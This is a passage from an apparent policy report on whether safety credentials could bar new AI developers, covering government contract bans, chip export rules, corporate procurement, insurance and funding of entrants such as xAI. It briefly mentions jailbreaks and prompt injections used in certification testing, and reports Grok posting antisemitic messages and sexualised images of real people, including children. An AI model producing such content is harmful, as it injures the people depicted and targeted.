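Anthropic could absorb the loss because it had so much other revenue. A $2 billion loss would have been about 14 percent of its annualised revenue in February and only 4 percent once that revenue reached $47 billion. Booth reported that annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion to nearly $20 billion within weeks, an increase almost three times the loss. The company also had little need of new money to survive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

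An entrant without customers can show investors only a forecast. Suppose it expects $500 million of revenue in its first full year of sales, including $200 million from agencies and their contractors. A ban like the one Hegseth announced would remove 40 percent of that forecast before the company had sold anything. The government share of sales may also be larger early on than later if the company starts with a specialised product for defence or intelligence work. In that case, a ban would also lead early investors to pay less for its first experiments.

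A legal victory might also come too late. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case. An entrant with $1 billion that spent $500 million a year and could not raise more until the court ruled would use up about $270 million in that time. Anthropic got its injunction in California after only 17 days, which would have helped an entrant a great deal. But the supporters who filed briefs for Anthropic in the Washington case included 149 former judges, former military leaders, and employees of OpenAI and Google. A little-known start-up might not attract such help, or might settle because the publicity would do it too much harm.

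This argument is weaker for an entrant that plans to sell only to consumers, or to businesses with no government work, because it loses little if the Pentagon excludes it. An entrant without a safety credential may also just be ineligible for some contracts, which is much less damaging than having the president denounce the company and order every agency to stop using its products. Hegseth's announcement frightened customers partly because he accused Anthropic of betraying the country, and a missing audit certificate would not imply that. The Anthropic case therefore gives a reason to think that exclusion could stop an entrant from raising money, but it is not an example of that happening.

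### Chinese models and federal contract work

Developers that the American government distrusts can still find private customers in the United States. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen found that American businesses, from start-ups to large corporations, were increasingly adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as the leading systems. Smalley (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, as the report's examples. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

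These companies did not wait for an American agency to approve the models. Official disapproval did not cut the models' developers off from capital either. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, yet it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The committees attribute the endurance of Chinese developers partly to state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A challenger may not need one government's contracts if another government funds it, but few American start-ups have that option.

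Private adoption of an open-weight model is also limited evidence that its developer can raise capital, because a business that runs the model on its own servers may pay the developer nothing. Some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so adoption may bring in more money later. Until it does, investors can't treat wide use as proof of future sales.

The report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive infrastructure. If Congress did so, the effect could spread through contractors much as it did with Anthropic. Tracing the models would be harder because, according to the committees, a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A contractor would have to ask each of its software suppliers which models they used, and those suppliers would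 have to ask theirs. Some companies would probably stop using Chinese models to avoid the question. An American start-up that had built its product on one would have to give up customers with federal contracts or replace the model, which the committees say can take months.

Government warnings alone may not change what private customers buy when the alternatives are expensive. The committees compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which the House intelligence committee called a threat in 2012. Small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and it worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The ban on Chinese models is still only a recommendation and already has opponents. The Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, has urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models and says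 their lower costs benefit companies across the economy (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

The proposed ban would exclude models by country of origin, so no safety credential could restore a Chinese developer's access. The ban might help some American challengers. The committees found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on both price and performance, and they want the country to build one. If federal contractors had to replace the Chinese models they now use, an American company developing such a model could point investors to customers who needed it.

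## Does access to chips depend on a developer's safety standing?

American rules on advanced AI chips depend mainly on where a company has its headquarters and where the chips end up, not on how safely it develops models. Chips would still be the most powerful benefit a safety coalition could withhold, because a developer that loses government customers can sell to others, but it can't build a model to sell without enough chips.

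### How developers get chips

When a developer buys chips outright, the seller takes little risk. It needs to know that the buyer has the money, which would be $600 million for the 20,000 chips in the earlier example, and that export law permits the sale. If orders exceed supply, it will probably serve a cloud company that buys every year before a start-up that may never order again.

Other developers rent chips by the hour, as MiniMax does for all of its research. A cloud provider can cut off a customer that stops paying, so it needs little assurance that the customer will stay in business. Cloud providers forbid some uses, such as attacks on other computers, but a customer can follow those terms without a safety credential.

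Contracts for years of capacity require much more trust. A provider may spend $38 billion on a one-gigawatt data centre because one developer has promised to use it, and would struggle to replace a tenant of that size. Anthropic can point to its revenue as evidence that it will be able to pay, but a start-up usually can't, so it may have to pay in advance or find a guarantor.

Suppliers also invest in their customers. Alphabet is giving Discovery Loop seed money and a year of computing. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft announced they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. A supplier that owns shares in a customer has an investor's reasons to examine the whole company, including the chance that an accident or a government ban will ruin it.

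Safety can therefore affect a developer's supply of chips through its credit, even if no contract mentions safety. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic could have affected supply more directly. Taken literally, Pete Hegseth's directive would have stopped Google from supplying Anthropic with computing, because Google also holds a Pentagon contract. Anthropic's access to chips arguably depended on its standing with one department until a court suspended the directive a few weeks later.

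### What the export rules require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips may leave the United States. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules for China in January. Officials had presumed that they would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. They now consider each application on its merits if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

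- the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States
- total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of its shipments to American customers
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that nobody under restrictions can use the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample of the chips before they leave.

If American customers have received two million H200s, Chinese customers can receive at most one million. The conditions keep Chinese orders from being filled ahead of those from American buyers, including new challengers. The laboratory checks whether the chips are as fast as the exporter has stated, but does not assess the models that the buyer will train on them.

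Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover computing provided over a network. A Chinese developer that could not import a chip could therefore use the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant, according to BIS (2026), to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip shipments. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive.

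Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence under the rule if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them.

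A cluster of that size is useful but far from the frontier. At the speed Denain and Wu assumed for the similar H800, 760 chips would need about 20 months for a training run of 10^25 operations. A Chinese developer might rent several clusters below the threshold, but BIS adds them together if the data centres share work over a network, as they would have to for a single large training run.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts sales to companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports them. If a Singaporean start-up and an American one each want to put chips in the same building in Singapore, only the Singaporean start-up's supplier needs a licence, however good that start-up's safety record. The Singaporean start-up's nationality is therefore a barrier to entry in Stigler's sense, because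 its American competitors do not bear the cost of licensing.

Large sales to friendly countries have come with security conditions too. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy tens of thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Such conditions are meant to keep the chips away from China, and a company could meet them without testing its models for dangerous abilities.

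### Attempts to make access conditional

The closest American precedent for a chip credential is a status that BIS created in 2024 for vetted data centres abroad, rather than for developers. Its purpose was to encourage "the responsible use of advanced computing integrated circuits". The danger BIS described was that foreign adversaries would use chips to build AI for their armed forces.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) made that status much more valuable. It set up worldwide licensing and limited how much computing power many countries could import. In an example from BIS's guidance, the chips of a company without the status count against the limit for the country where it builds. Once approved, the company receives its own allocation and no longer needs a licence for each shipment. The benefit was linked to safety if "safety" includes guarding chips against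 theft and misuse, but not if it means only testing models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it.

Congress is now considering further restrictions. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that it moved in July 2026 to add three measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled his support on 3 December. His approval was the last the measures needed to go into the bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The measures were not yet law on 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a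 century.

One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to include a way to detect diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version of the bill that would let the Commerce Department choose among methods such as site inspections and location checks. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Rehman objects that operators could move smuggled chips before an inspection if they knew when to expect it.

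Neither measure would make a developer's safety practices a condition of buying chips. But chip tracking could help enforce such a condition later, because a coalition would need to know whether a company it had refused was getting chips through someone else. In the Astral Codex Ten post that estimated the cost of safety testing, Scott Alexander wrote that some safety advocates want governments to be able to track where chips are and how people use them, partly to monitor a future pause in AI development. MIRI's draft treaty would use chip tracking in this way, but no government has adopted the treaty.

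The Commerce Department may have considered the models' safety when it restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the department acted after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards, but this account is weakly sourced. The restriction covered exports of the finished models and did not limit Anthropic's supply of chips.

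Existing export law is also poorly suited to imposing a safety condition on chip sales to American start-ups. It covers shipments out of the United States and later transfers abroad, but not a sale from Nvidia to a company in California. A safety condition on domestic sales would probably need a new law or an agreement among suppliers.

### What happened to Chinese developers

The best evidence of how chip restrictions affect developers comes from China. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, projected how much computing power the United States and China would each add in 2026. Astral Codex Ten reports that the United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the United States added the same amount in both cases, smuggled chips would account for about two-thirds of the computing power China added.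 In another scenario, in which China could buy one of Nvidia's better chips directly, the United States would add about twice as much as China.

None of these scenarios matches the rules that applied in 2026. The January rule allowed sales of the older H200 up to a volume limit, while direct sales of Blackwell chips stayed under a presumption of denial. Renting chips abroad remained possible until November, and a count of the computing added inside China excludes it. Smuggling also remains a concern. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into chip diversion, in which Nvidia was involved. The ratios of 31 and 10 are therefore useful for comparing policies but do not measure what happened.

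Chinese models have performed better than those ratios would suggest. Alexander estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. Yet in November, House chairmen reported that Chinese open-weight models were nearly as capable as the leading systems.

The developers of Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi had more chips than the restrictions were supposed to allow. Alexander attributes these models mainly to chips that Chinese companies bought before the controls and chips that smugglers later brought in through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Rented and state-subsidised computing also helped. He doubts that Chinese developers get more out of each chip than American ones, and says most such claims come from miscounting chips.

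Chinese developers also needed fewer chips for experiments because they were following the leaders. Releasing a model's weights saves chips too, because customers can run the model on hardware they own or rent from someone else. A developer short of chips can then reach many more users than it could serve itself, though it may earn little from them.

Restricting chips can therefore hold a developer back without keeping it out of the market. It probably hurts a company trying to lead more than one content to follow, because the leader has to run experiments that followers skip. It can also hurt a company's revenue more than its reputation, because serving paying customers takes computing capacity every day.

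The United States restricted these companies because of their nationality, not their safety record. A Chinese developer with an excellent safety record would face the same licensing rules as one with a poor record, and American developers can buy chips at home without an export licence, whatever their record. The Chinese case is therefore evidence about how much being cut off from chips harms a developer, but not about how a safety condition would work or how many companies would fail to meet it.

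An American start-up that failed a safety condition might be able to correct the problem and apply again, whereas DeepSeek, as a Chinese company, can't easily change its nationality. But if the start-up remained excluded, it would, unlike DeepSeek, have no stockpile of chips from before the restriction and probably no state fund behind it. Investors might give up on it long before it found another supply.

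### If Nvidia refused companies outside a coalition

Nvidia signed the White House Accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), along with five other companies. The accord has no provision for Nvidia to refuse chips to any developer. But a coalition that already includes the dominant chip supplier could add one, so it matters whether Nvidia would have reason to agree.

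The immediate cost to Nvidia of refusing a challenger depends on how many chips it can make. Suppose a challenger without a credential orders 20,000 chips at $30,000 each, and Nvidia would make $20,000 in profit on each. Refusing the order costs Nvidia nothing if coalition members would buy the same chips at the same price, but it costs $400 million in profit if Nvidia has chips to spare. A promise to refuse outsiders is therefore most believable during a shortage, which is also when challengers have the most trouble finding chips elsewhere.

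In return, Nvidia might protect the value of its shares in members such as Anthropic and reduce the risk that an accident at a careless company leads to strict limits on chip sales in general.

Refusing to supply some developers would probably harm Nvidia more in the long term. Each company it refuses could buy from its competitors instead. If there were fewer developers, those remaining would have more power to bargain over prices, and Google already designs its own chips. Nvidia's legal risk would also grow, because a supplier that agrees with its customers to refuse their competitors could face the same antitrust complaint as the railways that controlled the crossing at St Louis.

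Nvidia's lobbying also suggests that it would rather sell to more companies than fewer. In September, the month Nvidia signed the accord, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two chip makers were pressing the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. Nvidia's new leadership might take a different view, but the company seems unlikely to give up customers voluntarily unless a law requires its competitors to do the same.

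A challenger that Nvidia and the other signers refused could still go to companies outside the accord.

| Supplier | What it could offer a challenger | Signed the accord? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its own chips | Yes |
| Google | Its own chips (TPUs), through its cloud | Yes |
| AMD | Its own chips | No |
| Amazon | Its own chips (Trainium) and Nvidia's, through its cloud | No |
| Microsoft | Nvidia's chips and others, through its cloud | No |

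The largest gap would be the cloud companies, because Amazon and Microsoft already own many Nvidia chips and could rent them to a company that Nvidia refused to supply. To close the gap, Nvidia would have to limit whom cloud companies could serve as a condition of sale, as the January export rule does for buyers in China. Amazon and Microsoft would probably resist, because they would lose customers over an accord that neither has signed.

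AMD's and Amazon's chips are a realistic alternative to Nvidia's, although switching takes work. Developers have written much of their software for Nvidia's hardware, and programs that run fast on one design may run slowly on another until engineers rewrite parts of them. An entrant that has not yet built its systems has less to rewrite than an incumbent, and AI agents can now do some of this work.

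Even a modest difference in cost would matter to a company with a large computing bill. The earlier entrant spends $10 billion on computing and expects a profit of $2 billion. If using other chips made its computing 10 percent more expensive, it would lose half its profit, and at 20 percent it would lose all of it. The loss from a refusal by Nvidia therefore rises with the computing bill, while the price of an audit stays roughly the same. The common argument that huge computing costs make safety conditions negligible fails when a condition determines access to chips.

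An entrant that could get the credential would buy it to avoid this loss. One that could not would need enough chips from AMD or Amazon, where the leading developers have also reserved large amounts. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to use six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, and Anthropic is a major user of Amazon's. A challenger might therefore have to wait until the incumbents' orders were filled.

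## Do business customers and insurers require safety credentials?

Large companies check AI suppliers carefully, but mostly for security, privacy and reliability. There is little evidence that they ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Some insurers set conditions for covering AI, and these also concern everyday failures more than catastrophes. A start-up can avoid much of the checking by selling its model through a cloud company that its customers already use.

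### How a large company approves a supplier

A company that wants to sell software to a bank usually starts by filling in a long questionnaire. The bank's security staff then ask for evidence. This is often a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well the seller protects customers' data, or a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security. Lawyers negotiate who may see the data, how soon the seller must report a breach and how much it will pay if something goes wrong. An American hospital also needs a contract under HIPAA, a health privacy law, before a supplier may handle patient records. Finally, an internal risk team decides whether the product suits the job.

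Any software seller faces these checks. The main addition for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. To be certified, a company must show an auditor that it assigns responsibility for those systems, assesses their risks and keeps records. The auditor examines the process and does not measure how dangerous a model is. According to *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, a guide for companies that sell to large buyers, the 2026 edition of a standard supplier questionnaire now maps to ISO/IEC 42001, so buyers can ask about it more easily.

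Bank regulators have avoided prescribing a credential. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by what could go wrong in a particular use, regardless of how sophisticated the model is. In its example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

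A test for catastrophic risk measures the harm anyone could do with a model, while the bank wants to know about harm to itself and its customers. A frontier model that the bank uses only to draft memos might easily pass its review, even if the same model could help a criminal elsewhere design a virus.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no enforceable requirements, although it shows what examiners may look at, including how banks manage their suppliers. Earlier OCC guidance, issued in April, covers the validation of suppliers' models but excludes generative and agentic AI because they are changing so quickly. Tyche Consulting, which advises financial companies, points out that models a bank rents still come under general 2023 guidance on suppliers.

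This leaves each bank to decide what evidence is enough, and some want clearer rules. Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) says that examiners apply the 2023 guidance inconsistently. Ni's *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (2026) reports that executives at small banks want regulatory standards for the risks of their suppliers' AI. A small bank can't test a frontier model itself, so a recognised credential could save it a lot of work. This is a reason to expect future demand for one, but it doesn't show that banks already require it.

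### Which credentials deal with catastrophic risk

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to combining the two kinds of checking. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched with $15 million in seed money from backers including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. LRQA, an auditing company that works with AIUC, says each certified company's agents undergo thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. These include jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards, and prompt injections, which hide hostile instructions in material that an agent reads. Early adopters include the software companies UiPath and Intercom and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs.

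| Evidence | What it covers | Does it address catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Protection of customers' data | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Management of information security | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Management of AI systems and their risks | Only if the company includes it in its own risk assessment |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Safeguards on AI agents | Partly, since a jailbreak can release dangerous information |
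| Government review before release | National-security risks of frontier models | Yes |

A start-up needs the first two credentials in the table to sell almost any software to a bank. They add to its costs, but no safety coalition created them, and incumbents need them too. Only the last credential is mainly about the dangers that concern safety coalitions, and the government designed it for a handful of frontier developers.

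### What buyers say and what they do

Several organisations have surveyed businesses about how they choose AI, and all of them have something to sell. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, surveyed 100 senior technology leaders at very large companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports that these leaders named rapid gains in capability as a main reason for adopting Anthropic's models. G2, a software review site, asked a broader group of business buyers about AI software, according to Supply Chain Dive. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* covers executives in several industries. *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* summarises a survey of compliance teams that the ethics consultancy Ethisphere conducted with SpeakUp and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

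| Survey | Sample | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | 100 technology leaders | 81% of companies use or test at least three families of models |
| G2 | 1,169 decision-makers | Most have stricter requirements for AI software than for other technology; nearly half have changed software provider for better AI features |
| Verdantix | 306 executives | Buyers give priority to security and integration and prefer predictable prices |
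| Ethisphere and partners | 136 organisations | 15% mention AI in their codes of conduct for suppliers; 14% have audited at least half their suppliers |

None of these figures shows how many buyers ask for evidence about catastrophic risk. Gartner, a research company, lists safety among its criteria in *How to Evaluate LLMs Amid Disruptions Like DeepSeek*, but by safety it means finding bias and other risks in a model's answers. The Ethisphere survey suggests that many companies had barely begun to ask suppliers about AI in September 2025. *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* predicts that 70 percent of buyers will require evidence by 2027, but going from 15 percent to 70 percent in two years would be remarkably fast.

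Credentials can matter even when buyers choose on performance and price. A buyer can first reject any supplier without a SOC 2 report and then choose the best model from those that remain. Asked why it chose that model, it would truthfully answer "performance". A start-up could therefore lose a sale because it lacks a credential, even if buyers in every survey rank capability first.

Actual purchases are more persuasive, and many American businesses chose cheap Chinese open-weight models despite the official disapproval described earlier. A company that runs such a model on its own servers doesn't have to trust the developer with its data, which removes one of the main reasons for a security review. Challengers also benefit when companies use several models, since a company that already uses three may be willing to try a fourth.

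### Who pays when something goes wrong

Buyers care about the cost of a failure as well as its likelihood, because they may have to pay for it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that developers limit their liability in contracts, which leaves much of the risk with customers. Suppose a bank pays a developer $2 million a year and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If a mistake by the model costs the bank $50 million, the bank has to bear $48 million of it.

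A bank could ask for a higher limit on the developer's liability, but that helps only if the developer can pay. CSIS reports that even OpenAI could get only about $300 million of insurance, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. The same settlement would bankrupt a start-up that had raised $1 billion. An incumbent's wealth therefore gives it an advantage with cautious customers that a challenger can't gain by passing safety tests.

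Insurance could narrow that gap. CSIS notes that businesses routinely refuse suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant cover, so an insurance policy can work as a credential. The paper gives an example from shipping. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so most of the world's tankers stopped carrying the oil. AI has no equivalent requirement, so a company can use a model without insurance if it accepts the risk.

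### What insurers exclude

American insurers are preparing to cover less AI risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms through its Insurance Services Office, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, and the other two remove parts of that cover. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion of almost any use or development of AI from policies that protect directors and professionals.

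CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) describes exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. But an insurer that is allowed to use an exclusion may not do so. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that researchers at the think tank RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted Verisk's exclusions. The researchers found that the largest group of insurers neither covered nor excluded AI explicitly, which leaves customers to argue about coverage after a loss.

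These exclusions would not give developers with safety credentials an advantage. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk's definition of generative AI, which includes any machine-learning system that can create content such as text, images or code. The definition does not distinguish between models that have passed a safety test and those that haven't. A customer with the exclusion would lose the same cover whether it bought from OpenAI or from an unknown challenger, which could shrink the market for both.

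### What insurers will cover, and on what terms

Policies that explicitly cover AI are still a small market. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are moving towards explicit cover while American insurers concentrate on exclusions. CFC, for example, added AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, according to CSIS. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that it later added AI cover to its intellectual property policy. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies have not bought a policy specifically for AI. Kenneally's company wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks, so she has an interest in the market growing.

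Some of the new policies depend on checks. Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer governs its AI before they will cover it. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and then insured its performance. ElevenLabs obtained insurance for its voice agents, and LRQA says AIUC-1 certification "unlocked" it. This is the clearest case of a safety-linked benefit in the private market, although LRQA sells services around the standard. In all three cases, the check was a condition for getting cover. Insurers do not yet seem to publish discounts for audited models, which would show how much they value an audit.

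AIUC sells both certification and insurance, so it might be tempted to certify weak agents to win customers. But if it bears some of the loss when an agent it insures fails, it has the kind of stake that Holmstrom and Tirole require of a credible monitor. Investors might therefore learn more from an insurer's approval than from an ordinary audit certificate.

An insurer's approval would still reveal little about catastrophic risk. According to CSIS, cover is capped at $25 million to $50 million per customer, a tiny fraction of the losses from a major disaster. Insurers also learn from past claims, and 150 of the 249 generative AI lawsuits that RAND examined concerned intellectual property or improper training. An insurer relying on that record would worry more about where a developer got its training data than about biological weapons.

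*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) suggests that frontier developers form a mutual insurer, a company owned by those it insures. The insurer would enforce safety standards and have members review one another's incidents. Members would have good reason to keep out a careless company because their own money would be at stake. But they would also be deciding whether to admit a competitor, so if customers came to demand this insurance, newcomers would need a right to join on fair terms.

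### Selling through a cloud platform

A start-up may not need to persuade each bank separately, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell other developers' models through their clouds. In the simplest arrangement, the cloud company runs a copy of the model on its own servers, so the customer's data stays with a supplier its security team has already approved. The customer can also use its existing contract and account.

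Cloud companies can add a model quickly, even one from a developer that the American government distrusts. In January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon offered DeepSeek's R1 within two weeks of its release, and Microsoft said it had tested the model's safety first. For Microsoft's customers, that check took the place of any credential from DeepSeek. But R1 was an open-weight model, so neither company needed a contract with DeepSeek, whereas a start-up that wants to be paid for a closed model has to negotiate one with the cloud company.

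Even with the cloud company's approval, a bank still has to decide whether the model is accurate enough for the job. The start-up also becomes a supplier to the bank's supplier, and the Consumer Bankers Association and other trade groups want regulators to clarify how far banks must supervise such companies directly. Strict requirements would bring back some of the work that selling through a cloud company avoids.

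The start-up also has to pay to sell through a cloud. Suppose 200 banks would each pay it $1 million a year. If it sells directly, each bank's review costs it $50,000 and takes six months, so it keeps $90 million in the first year. If it sells through a cloud, it pays $500,000 for one review, waits a month and gives up 20 percent of its revenue, so it keeps about $146 million in the first year. In each later year, it keeps $160 million through the cloud, compared with $200 million from direct sales. It might therefore start on a cloud and move its largest customers to direct contracts later. Real commissions are mostly private and could be higher or lower.

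The commission could cost a company trying to match the leaders far more than a credential would. Giving up 20 percent of its revenue would cost the earlier entrant with the wide margin $2.4 billion, more than its expected profit and 24 times the price of its credential.

A cloud company will usually also want other promises. The start-up may have to pass its security review, give notice before changing the model and cover legal claims over copyright. The start-up also comes to depend on a company that sells its own competing models. If one cloud company began to require a safety credential, the start-up could turn to the other two. If all three did, it would have to go back to selling to banks one at a time, and in the example it would keep $56 million less in its first year.

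## What do the recent well-funded entrants show?

Since 2024, several well-known AI researchers have raised a billion dollars without a safety credential, some before they had a product or even a finished model. Investors evidently do not insist on credentials today. But when they made these decisions, almost no contract or supply of chips depended on a credential, so the funding rounds are weaker evidence of what investors would do if contracts or chips did depend on one.

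### Six entrants compared

The table compares six companies that set out to build advanced models of their own. xAI is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and is called SpaceXAI. The last column lists only credentials that a company had announced by the time it raised the money.

| Company | Start | Capital raised | Valuation | Lead or main investors | Chips | Safety credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
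| xAI (SpaceXAI) | 2023 | About $42 billion by January 2026, including debt | $250 billion when SpaceX bought it in February 2026 | Valor Equity Partners, Fidelity, Qatar Investment Authority | Nvidia, in its own data centres | Membership of two voluntary schemes |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | $7 billion to $12 billion | About $32 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Greenoaks, DST Global, Nvidia | Mainly Google's at first, now Nvidia's too | None |
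| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | More than $2 billion | $12 billion in July 2025; in talks at $40 billion | Andreessen Horowitz | Nvidia | None |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | About $2.1 billion by October 2025 | $8 billion in October 2025 | Nvidia | Nvidia | None |
| Mirendil | Launched June 2026 | $1.2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | $5 billion (reported) | Kleiner Perkins, Clearlake Capital, Andreessen Horowitz | Google and Nvidia | None |
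| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | Undisclosed; in talks at about $10 billion in August | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures | Supplied by Alphabet | None |

SSI's total is the least certain. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts it at more than $7 billion, citing PitchBook data. According to 凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), SSI had raised that much before Nvidia invested in July 2026. Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia invested $5 billion, which would bring the total to $12 billion. But the two earlier rounds that 凤凰网 describes add up to only $3 billion, or $8 billion with Nvidia's investment.

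All six companies in the table have taken money from Nvidia or from Google's parent, Alphabet. Both suppliers could have required a safety credential before investing, but none of the companies has announced such a condition.

### xAI's fundraising and its safety record

xAI raised far more than the other five while competitors and governments criticised its safety practice. It did hold a credential of a weak kind. In May 2024 it was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and a few days later it announced a $6 billion round at a valuation of $24 billion. According to CNBC, it had given up its legal status as a public benefit corporation earlier that month. That status lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

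The signatories had promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. xAI published a draft that month and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages, including praise for Hitler. A day later the company released a new model, Grok 4, without a report on its safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this reckless and irresponsible. At the end of the month xAI signed only the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice.

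None of this stopped xAI from raising money. It raised another $6 billion in December 2024 and $10 billion, half of it debt, in mid-2025. In January 2026, while regulators in several countries were looking into Grok's sexualised images of real people, including children, xAI announced a $20 billion round, exceeding its $15 billion target. The round reportedly valued the company at about $230 billion, nearly ten times its May 2024 valuation.

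xAI's record is strong evidence that investors will tolerate poor safety practice, at least from Musk. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary challenger, because Musk could raise money from his other companies when few founders have that option. SpaceX reportedly invested $2 billion in xAI in 2025, and Tesla disclosed another $2 billion investment in January 2026.

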